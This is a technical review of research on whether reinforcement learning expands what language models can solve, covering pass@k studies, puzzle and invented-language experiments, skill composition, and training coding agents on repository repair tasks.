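The square root of R is the "noise ceiling", the highest correlation to expect between a prediction made before training and the average gains. It was about 0.9 for both starting models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between the two groups. The median correlations between individual runs were lower, at 0.50 and 0.33.

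The two starting models' average gains were only weakly correlated (0.25) across the 152 problems that both solved at least occasionally. Which problems a model improved on therefore depended heavily on the starting model, not just on how easy each problem was to learn.

The gains were still hard to predict from the starting model alone. Its success rate on a problem correlated with the average gain at only 0.19 or 0.29, depending on the model. The gains of one already trained model predicted a new run's gains better than any measure Duan could take before training.

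Shared training data could explain some of the agreement between runs, but for the R1-based model, the similarity between a test problem's wording and the public training problems had almost no correlation with the model's gain on that problem (0.04). The runs also agreed on competition problems from 2025 and 2026.

These results suggest that the starting model has partly developed abilities that different training runs strengthen in similar ways. They don't rule out that reinforcement learning can also add new abilities, because Duan left out problems that the starting model never solved. Scores on some problems may also have improved in every run because the models learned to finish within the token limit, an effect the study didn't separate from gains in reliability.

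## Problems the starting model never solves

A new ability would be easiest to see on problems that the starting model never solved, which Duan's study left out. Yue and colleagues found almost no sign of new abilities in mathematics and ordinary programming, which are common in pretraining data. Other researchers have tested puzzles, an invented programming language and artificial arithmetic, which are rare or absent in that data. In several of these studies, models that had failed in many attempts before training learned to solve most problems of the same kind.

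These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems the starting model never solves. In most of the experiments, though, the model already had the separate skills it needed, and the researchers designed the training so that the model could earn some reward before it could solve the hardest problems. Ordinary training runs focus mostly on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

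### Longer training in ProRL

The ProRL models that Wu and Yang tested came from an NVIDIA project on whether reinforcement learning achieves more when it runs for much longer than usual. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, describe the recipe. It starts from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and modifies GRPO so that the model keeps trying varied answers. It discards groups of attempts that all pass or all fail. It also applies a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy. From time to time, the current model replaces that copy so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model back towards its starting point.

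NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that the second version trained for more than 3,000 steps in five subject areas, with sustained gains in pass@1 and pass@k. In Wu's counts, which allowed up to thousands of attempts per question, the first version solved 36 questions that its starting model failed, but failed 163 that its starting model solved.

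Of the 48 questions that the second version newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics. This seems to support the view that long training helps most where the starting model is weakest. But the starting model also failed far more questions outside mathematics, 705 compared with 136. The trained model solved 5.5% of those 705 and 6.6% of the 136, so its rate of new successes was about the same. (The non-mathematical questions did include a test of factual recall, which practice on puzzles would not improve.)

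Wu's best evidence that reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems comes from three kinds of puzzle. On these, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. In one, the model has to infer the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. In the second, it has to plan how robot arms should move boxes, and in the third, it has to colour a network of 20 points so that no two linked points match.

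### A sudden rise in an invented programming language

The clearest case in programming comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Part of its benchmark, DELTA, adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining and explained its rules in the prompt. A program's only working parts are "pullers", which remove the colour at the front of the tape and choose the next step based on it, and "painters", which add a colour to the end.

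In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue (GGRBB). The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures would be unlikely if the average success rate were above about 1 in 4,300. The true rate may not have been exactly zero, but it was too low for ordinary training. GRPO, using 48 problems per training step and 16 attempts at each, made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test.

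Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, making the reward equal to the share of tests a program passed. Suppose a problem has 20 test tapes, ten of which contain GGRBB. A program that rejects every tape passes half the tests. A program that looks only for GGR accepts all ten tapes that contain GGRBB and perhaps three that don't, so it passes 17 of the 20 tests. If a group contains six programs of the first kind and two of the second, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.85. GRPO gives the better two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, the same values as in the Fibonacci example, where two of eight programs worked. The model learns to write programs that look for part of the sequence, even though none of the eight solves the problem.

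The same arithmetic may explain why partial credit was not enough, since partial credit can reinforce a nearly correct program as strongly as a correct one. In the experiment, the average share of tests passed stopped rising after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed every test.

The researchers then took the partly trained model and rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs succeeded. At the standard settings, the model would have written about 346,000 programs in that time and seen each of the 742 training problems about 29 times. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole HAS test set. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period with little visible progress.

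Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment the model discovered the key strategy. But steady growth can also look sudden. A single success in 16 attempts at a problem gets an advantage of +3.87, and as the success rate rises, later updates have more successes to reinforce. A rate that starts at 0.01% and doubles every 50 steps is only 1.3% after 350 steps, but reaches 41% after 600. A model can therefore still be learning while its curve looks flat, and a team that ended the run after 300 steps could wrongly conclude that the problems were out of reach.

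Sun and colleagues also tried other ways to get training started or speed it up:

- Training first on easier families and then on REGEX, which also involves matching colour patterns, led to near-complete mastery of HAS. COMPR, a family of similar difficulty that treats the colours as binary numbers, did not help.
- Putting earlier successful programs back into later groups brought the jump forward, but the model then took longer to reach its final score.
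- Showing the model which tests had failed also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong program even after reading the feedback.

Partial credit did not work on PREPEND, a harder family of problems. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed all of them.

The HAS result contradicts the strong claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it could already do in a practical number of attempts. It does not show that the model invented its whole solution, because the starting model probably knew a good deal about pattern matching from ordinary programming, and training may have taught it to express that knowledge in an unfamiliar language. The skill was also narrow, since the training and test problems came from the same family.

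### Which skills transferred

To see how far such skills carry over, Sun and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Each program had to give an object's exact position at a given time, and the researchers checked the answer against a physics engine. They trained on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. The starting model solved a few of these, so they rewarded full passes from the beginning. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

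| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as the training problems | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two trained skills in one problem | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as a path that repeats forever | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the problems that combined two skills, such as a moving box with gravity. Sun and colleagues suggest that these skills are easy to combine in programs because a programmer can join the code for one effect to the code for another. The trained model failed on unusual motion, such as a repeating path. A fully correct simulator would handle this, so the model's programs probably relied on conditions that were common in the training problems.

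In mathematics, models were much worse at combining skills they had learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trained models on pairs of skills but never on a problem that needed both. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but they almost always failed when a problem required both.

### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested combination directly by training a model to predict what functions would do to a string of letters. The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training, then practised combinations of them with reinforcement learning.

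Suppose f reverses a string and g adds "xy" to the end. For the input "cat", f gives "tac", so g(f(x)) gives "tacxy". The other order, f(g(x)), gives "yxtac". The model therefore has to remember the intermediate string and apply the functions in the right order. If a third function then removes the first letter of "tacxy", the result is "acxy".

After reinforcement learning, the model could combine functions in ways it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions, longer than any in its training. It also got better at combining skills in a different task if it already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues add in their post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions alone made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

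Ordinary sharpening would not explain this well. If a model gets single functions right 90% of the time and can chain them, it should solve about 81% of pairs and 66% of chains of four. A model that is good at single functions but fails on pairs can't chain them, and making it more accurate on each function won't teach it to. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such learning because they used tasks the base model already did well on when given many attempts.

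*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan's post. The task was to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had included chains of two, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five produced large gains. When SFT had covered only individual problems, reinforcement learning produced no gain. The difficulty of the training chains may explain part of the disagreement. The post reports success with even simple combinations, while a model that has never combined problems may complete a chain of three to five so rarely that it earns almost no reward.

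Practice on combinations also helps with more realistic mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became a quantity in the next. They trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average success rates, and the comparison models already solved many of the problems, so the gains may reflect greater reliability on those problems more than an ability to solve new ones.

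*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but that practicing the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. This matters for models that use software tools, because a model may be able to search a database and update a calendar without being able to use the result of one to do the other.

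### Controlling what the model saw in pretraining

Nobody outside the developer knows what most models' pretraining data contained, so a skill that seems new may be one the model already had but rarely used. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models. (This Yue is not the lead author of the coverage study.) Each model had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems, set in places such as zoos and schools. An answer counted as correct only if the final number and every reasoning step were right.

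In the main experiment, the pretraining problems needed two to ten arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 200,000 examples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found in released models. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost no success. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably help the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

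Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning works best at the "edge of competence", on problems that a model usually fails but solves at least once in many attempts. They recommend retesting the model during training, because it may later be able to solve problems that were too hard at the start.

Another experiment varied how often one type of story appeared in pretraining. The model saw only the simplest problems of that type, with two operations each, but saw problems of a more common type with up to 20 operations. When the rare type made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not teach the model to apply its arithmetic to those stories. At 1%, the model learned through reinforcement learning to solve even 20-operation problems of the rare type, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

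Mid-training, which continued next-token training on problems near the model's limit, also helped. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Some of the improvement that developers credit to reinforcement learning may therefore depend on mid-training data.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar experiment with an artificial language of symbols. Pretraining taught a model individual rewriting rules, and reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

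These experiments give the best evidence about cause, because the researchers knew what was in the models' training data. The exact thresholds are less certain to apply elsewhere. A model with 100 million parameters trained on artificial arithmetic is very different from one with hundreds of billions of parameters trained on much of the web, and 1% of a web-scale dataset would be an enormous amount of text.

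### Mazes and models that read images

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained a model that takes images as well as text to find its way through artificial mazes. They controlled the difficulty through the length of the path and the number of turns. The trained model solved some mazes on which the starting model scored 0% however many attempts the researchers allowed. It also improved on two benchmarks that use real maps, without training on them.

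In mazes, as in other long tasks, greater reliability at each step can look like a new ability. A model that chooses each of ten moves correctly 30% of the time completes the maze about six times in a million attempts, which would appear as 0% in any practical test. At 90% per move, it completes the maze 35% of the time. The improvement on real maps shows that the model learned more than the layouts of particular mazes, but that improvement could also come from choosing individual moves more reliably.

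### Why ordinary runs rarely show new abilities

If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no signal from it. Even when a few attempts succeed, GRPO favours problems that the model already solves fairly often. Suppose a problem has one correct approach, which the model takes with probability p, and an update affects only that choice. With large groups, the average push on the raw score for the correct approach is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A small rise in that score changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

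change in p ∝ (p(1 − p))^1.5.

The model therefore improves almost five times as fast on a problem it solves half the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. The factor is 127 when compared with a problem it solves 1% of the time, and nearly 4,000 at 0.1%. This calculation covers only the direct effect of practicing a problem, but in a real run, practice on one problem also affects performance on others.

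*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports how success rates on MATH-500 problems changed after reinforcement learning, grouped by how often the base model had solved each problem in 256 attempts. Success rates rose substantially on problems the base model had solved moderately often, but barely changed on those it had never or almost never solved. Some problems it had solved occasionally became even less likely to be solved. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls this a "winner-take-all" effect and reports that concentrating training on problems with a low chance of success improved pass@k.

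Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the problem partly to pretraining. They demonstrated primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the network had first learned from data in which some digits were common and others rare, later reinforcement learning on a balanced set narrowed its coverage. A network that started with random parameters did not lose coverage in this way.

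They then examined how far reinforcement learning had changed released language models, by comparing each one with a straight-line approximation,

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where f is the model's output, θ₀ its parameters before training and θ its parameters afterwards. The approximation works well only if training has left the network's internal representations mostly intact. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, including one trained on code, the divergence between the approximation and the real model was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained with SFT, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The SFT models may simply have had much more training, so the gap is not necessarily due to the method. Still, the result suggests that typical reinforcement learning makes fairly small adjustments to what a model already has.

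Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems of different difficulty. They left out problems that the model still could not solve after training, so even the hard set contained problems it could learn to solve. The table shows pass@128 on three benchmarks after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
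| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on easy ones, though its gains over the starting model were small (on MATH-500, 0.2 points is one problem). When the researchers continued training to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell overall but kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones, so the overall average did not show the gain.

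Wu and colleagues also saw forgetting increase during an ordinary run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it on olympiad mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of problems that only the trained model solved fell from 13 to 5, while the number that only the starting model solved rose from 22 to 61.

Forgetting may explain why long training looks better on unfamiliar puzzles than on mathematics. If a model can't solve any Manufactoria problems at the start, it has no earlier successes on them to lose. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at other tasks.

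### Spending more attempts on hard problems

One remedy is to keep sampling attempts at a hard problem until one succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 3,000 attempts, or about 187 groups of 16, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers can do this for selected problems, especially if they stop sampling easy ones early, but it doesn't help if the chance of success is one in a billion.

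Hints can make a model more likely to solve a problem without giving it more attempts. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes adding a hint only when every attempt at a problem has failed. The best hints named the knowledge a solution needed without giving its steps or the answer. Hints that the model wrote for itself worked, but hints from a stronger model worked better. When the hints come from a stronger model, some of what the trained model learns comes from that model too.

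*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that problems far beyond a model's ability give a weak training signal and can make the model worse. This agrees with Zhang's finding that the most useful problems are those a model can only just solve. Teams that keep only problems the starting model already solves fairly often therefore leave out most of the problems that could expand what it can solve.

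### New discoveries as evidence

Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks. A discovery by a larger, more heavily trained model would be a different kind of evidence. If such a model found a faster algorithm for a problem that had been open for decades, and experts verified it, the model could not have copied the solution from its pretraining data. A model that was only good at producing plausible text would also be very unlikely to find a working algorithm.

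Even so, the discovery would not show how much reinforcement learning had contributed. Pretraining might have supplied the techniques that the model combined, and a long search might have made up for a low chance of success on each attempt. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem and a comparable amount of compute, then check whether it ever produced the same ideas.

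## Agents that repair real software repositories

To fix a bug in a large program, a developer has to find the cause among many files, change the right lines and check that nothing else has broken. Language models now do this work as agents, running commands, reading the results and editing files over dozens or hundreds of turns. The models that companies train for this are far larger than those in the puzzle and maze experiments.

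The clearest recent figures come from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In 2026 it further trained two of Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Their scores rose by 4 to 12 percentage points, so Moonshot's training had left room for improvement. But the scores count single attempts, so they don't show whether the new models can fix bugs that the old ones couldn't fix in any number of attempts.

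### From a bug report to a reward

Most training tasks copy the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, or "issues", on GitHub. The model receives an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks that people have checked.

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) describe how to make these tasks automatically. They start with pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved an issue and added or changed tests, and they separate the fix from the tests. An AI agent works out how to install the project in a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs. The test suite then runs twice, first with only the new tests and then with the human fix as well. At least one test must fail the first time and pass the second. The researchers repeat the runs three times to remove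 tests with unstable results, and they use three language models to filter out issues that are too vague. They kept 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from about 580,000 candidates.

During training, the agent tries to write its own fix. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about the coding model in the Cursor editor, describes a rollout as a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on, each followed by a response y from a tool. The model picks its next action from

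π(aₜ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the task. A response might be the contents of a file or an error message. Actions can change the files, so a bad early edit affects everything that follows. The reward depends on the final state of the code, and in the simplest version it is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

Repairing a repository takes many more turns than solving a contest problem, which needs only one long answer. Lambert showed a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a training run. The median competitive programming rollout took 34 minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. At that median, eight attempts at one repository task take about 12 hours of total running time, although they can run in parallel. GRPO also gives every turn of a successful attempt the same credit.

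Long attempts can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Composer 2 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 both learn to summarise their progress and continue from the summary. In Composer 2's case, the final reward also applies to the summaries, so training makes summaries that leave out something important less likely.

### Open models in 2025

In *SWE-RL*, Wei and others (2025) rewarded a model for how closely its patch, the text of its code change, matched the human developer's, instead of running tests. This takes little compute and gives partial credit, but it can score an incorrect patch above a correct one. One common measure of similarity between two lines is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both. If the human fix is "if n <= limit:", the incorrect "if n < limit:" scores 0.96 by this measure, while the correct "if not n > limit:"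 scores 0.77.

*Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes training a model first on a fixed workflow, with separate steps for finding the faulty code and editing it, to prepare it to work more freely as an agent. The fixed-workflow version scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It also used mid-training, a "cold-start" stage and extra computation at test time, so the score doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

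The open model DeepSWE is a simpler case. Luo and others (2025) trained it from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning, with no new supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it for passing tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on SWE-bench Verified of 29.1% for Qwen3-32B and 42.2% for DeepSWE. Each score is the better of two results from different harnesses, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. Using the better result reduces the risk that Qwen3-32B scored badly only because the tools were unfamiliar.

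DeepSWE's improvement did not carry over to all programming tasks. On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing, it scored 27.3%, compared with 28.9% for Qwen3-32B. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes through a command line, it scored 4.9%, compared with 7.5% for Qwen3-32B. Both drops are small enough to be noise.

### Cognition's SWE-1.7 and SWE-2

*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cognition built by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7 and released in July. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes its successor, which was trained from the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 and released in September. The main benchmark, FrontierCode, is Cognition's own and grades code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them.

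| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (a benchmark, not the model) | – | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

(The September announcement lists SWE-1.7 at 42.0% on FrontierCode, not 42.3%.)

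SWE-2 gained between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each of its four benchmarks, but its failure rate fell by 38% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 11.7% to 7.2%, and by only 7% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4. It scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, about half the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57.9%). On the other three benchmarks, it was close to or ahead of the leading closed models.

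FrontierCode 1.1 Main has 100 tasks, and Cognition ran each model three times per task. A score near 50% has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but a 5.8-point gain on this benchmark alone would be weak evidence of improvement. Similar gains on three other benchmarks make chance an unlikely explanation. SWE-1.7's 12.2-point gain is stronger evidence.

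Cognition built both the models and FrontierCode, so its idea of good software engineering may have shaped both the training and the test. SWE-1.7 improved most on FrontierCode and less on the two outside benchmarks. GLM-5.2 nearly matched SWE-1.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 81.0%, but scored only 24.5% on FrontierCode. This could mean that FrontierCode measures something important that other tests miss, or that Cognition's training tasks resemble its benchmark. SWE-2's gains were much more even across the three benchmarks, so this concern applies less to them.

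The choice of starting model often mattered more than Cognition's training. Before Cognition trained it, Kimi K3 scored 30.8 points higher than SWE-1.7 on DeepSWE 1.1 and 13.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's reinforcement learning then added 4.5 points on DeepSWE 1.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. Moonshot's reinforcement learning also contributed to K3's scores, so these figures don't compare pretraining with reinforcement learning.

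### Keeping the attempts varied

Pan and colleagues found that a strong model can stop exploring during training, a problem called entropy collapse, and that its reward then levels off within a few hundred steps. One of their remedies was top-p sampling, which prevents the model from choosing the least likely tokens during rollouts.

It may seem odd that removing options keeps a model's attempts varied. Pan and colleagues explain it with three possible tokens, the third very unlikely. If the model chooses the third, the gradient of log p₃ with respect to the tokens' raw scores is

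(−p₁, −p₂, p₁ + p₂).

Very unlikely tokens often appear in attempts that have already gone wrong, so their advantage is usually negative, which reverses the signs of the score changes. The update lowers the third token's score and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most.

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and it samples the third. After an update with an advantage of −1 and an unrealistically large step size of 1, the probabilities are about 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The second token has become less likely, even though the model didn't try it in this attempt. Top-p sampling prevents this particular update because the model doesn't choose the third token.

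### Charging for cost

Reinforcement learning can make an agent slow. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported that an earlier Cognition model had begun to overthink and check its work too often. Users similarly complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks.

For SWE-2, Cognition put a price on each attempt:

R = S − λₑC.

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λₑ sets how much that cost matters at effort level e. Cognition trained SWE-2's three effort levels (medium, high and max) in one run. It matched each λₑ to the rate at which extra spending raised the starting model's success rate at that level.

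Suppose that at medium effort, spending one more dollar per task would raise the success rate by 4 percentage points. With a spending penalty λ of 0.04 per dollar, the extra dollar adds 0.04 to the average reward through solved tasks and subtracts 0.04 through the penalty, so the model can't raise its average reward just by spending more or less. It has to solve more tasks for the same money, or the same number for less. At high effort, an extra dollar might add only 1 percentage point, so λ would be 0.01.

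A cost penalty also gives a training signal when every attempt succeeds, because cheaper successes get higher rewards. When every attempt fails, it favours the cheaper failures. But GRPO can exaggerate small differences between equally correct attempts because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts succeed, with four costing $1.00 and four costing $1.02, the cheaper four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if four had succeeded and four had failed at equal cost. The Cursor team leaves out the division for this reason.

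On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, SWE-1.7 took an average of 127 steps per run, while SWE-2 took 53 at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 at 81% lower cost. It also started changing the code sooner, typically at about step 18, while SWE-1.7 typically took 48 steps to get there. Cognition attributes most of the saving to better judgement about which parts of the code to read. But the two were trained from different starting models, so the fall in steps can't be credited to the new reward alone.

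### Is there a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues say that their gains challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", because Kimi K2.7 had already had extensive reinforcement learning. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the idea, that a heavily trained model can't improve with more of the same training. But Khatri and colleagues had earlier found that the level at which training stalls depends on the recipe. Cognition used its own tasks, stability measures and harness, so it may have passed the limit of Moonshot's recipe without getting near any limit set by pretraining.

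The results are much weaker evidence about the limit of what the model can solve at all, because sharpening would also raise single-attempt scores. On long tasks, very small improvements in reliability are enough to raise these scores. If a task took 80 independent steps and all had to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 98.98% to 99.14% would lift the overall score from 44% to 50%, the same increase Kimi K3 showed on FrontierCode.

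To test whether training added new abilities, Cognition would need to give each Kimi model many attempts at the tasks that only its trained successor solved. The best available evidence on this question comes from Composer 2, which the Cursor team trained from Kimi K2.5. During reinforcement learning, its average score and its best-of-K score (the best of several attempts at each task) both kept rising on held-out tasks. The team concluded that training was both widening the range of tasks the model could solve and making it favour solutions it already had.

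This conflicts with the pattern found by Yue and colleagues, in which coverage stalls or falls as the average rises. One reason may be that the Cursor team never trained on the same prompt twice. Chen and colleagues traced much of the loss of coverage to repeated training on problems a model had already solved. But a higher best-of-K score doesn't necessarily mean the model can now find solutions that the starting model couldn't. If training raised the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 15%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would rise from 34% to 73%. Giving the starting model many more attempts would be a better test.

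### When the model rarely succeeds

Smaller models may solve too few repository tasks to learn from them. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks with only a few GPUs. The first run collapsed. A series of fixes made training stable, but the model still didn't learn. Verma concluded that a model of this size couldn't solve bugs that require working across a full repository.

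GRPO learns little when almost every attempt fails, so Verma turned to on-policy distillation, which can learn from failed attempts. DeepSWE, SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 all started from models that already solved between 29% and 44% of the tasks on at least one repository benchmark.

Agents can also learn a great deal from SFT alone. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples of agents at work and compared the result with other models built on the same base model.

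| Model | Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none added | 29.1% | 7.5% | 22.8% |
| DeepSWE | reinforcement learning, 4,500 tasks | 42.2% | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | SFT, 264,000 examples | 41.9% | 25.1% | 40.9% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | SFT, 100,000 examples | 54.0% | 26.2% | 44.8% |

Another model trained by reinforcement learning scored 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on 18,000 examples scored 51.0% and one fine-tuned on 25,000 examples scored 49.4%. At this size, supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as the available reinforcement learning runs.

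The models in this comparison learned from different tasks, so it does not show that SFT is the better method in general. The choice of tasks alone can make a very large difference. When Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model separately on 10,000 examples from each of 95 sources, its scores on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks ranged from 0% to 32.3%. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT also gave them an 8-billion-parameter model that did better, on average, than their best model trained in a single stage. The SFT examples came from stronger models, usually GLM-4.7, and reinforcement learning had probably helped to train those models.

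### Many teachers, one model

The same difficulty affects Kimi K3, the starting model for SWE-2. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several effort levels. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three subject areas and three effort levels, then distilled them into one model.

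*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar merge by on-policy distillation from four teachers, one of which specializes in long coding and cybersecurity tasks. Its developers limit the teacher's score for each token to between −c and c so that no token dominates the update. If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gave it 0.1%, the usual score would be −6.2, but with c set to 2 it would be −2. The objective includes the student's commands but leaves out the tools' replies, because the student didn't write them.

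The student model trains on its own attempts so that it learns to deal with its own mistakes. *SWE-OPD* (2026) points out that an early error can change the repository and affect every later decision. A recording of a teacher model's successful attempt might never show what to do after that error, but when the student makes the error itself, the teacher can score the student's next steps.

This mixture of methods makes it hard to say how much of SWE-2's final score comes from reinforcement learning. Cognition's own training run added 5.8 points on FrontierCode, but Kimi K3's starting score of 44.2% already included whatever the nine teachers had learned from rewards.

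Earlier training can also change how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Cursor team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of extra next-token training on code, then put each through a short supervised fine-tuning stage and the same reinforcement learning setup. Copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps.

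Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained with fewer outside influences. The company kept AI-written text out of pretraining as far as it could, used no other company's models as teachers, and began reinforcement learning on a model that had seen no reasoning traces. That makes it unlikely that the model's reasoning style came from another reasoning model. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for agentic coding and tool use, and merged them. The finished model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks. But the company also used extra training on code and distillation from its own models, so the score can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

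### The share of computing power

SemiAnalysis attributes 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the end of 2026 to post-training and reinforcement learning, an estimate Lambert took from the website OfficeChai. Long rollouts help explain that share. As recently as June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

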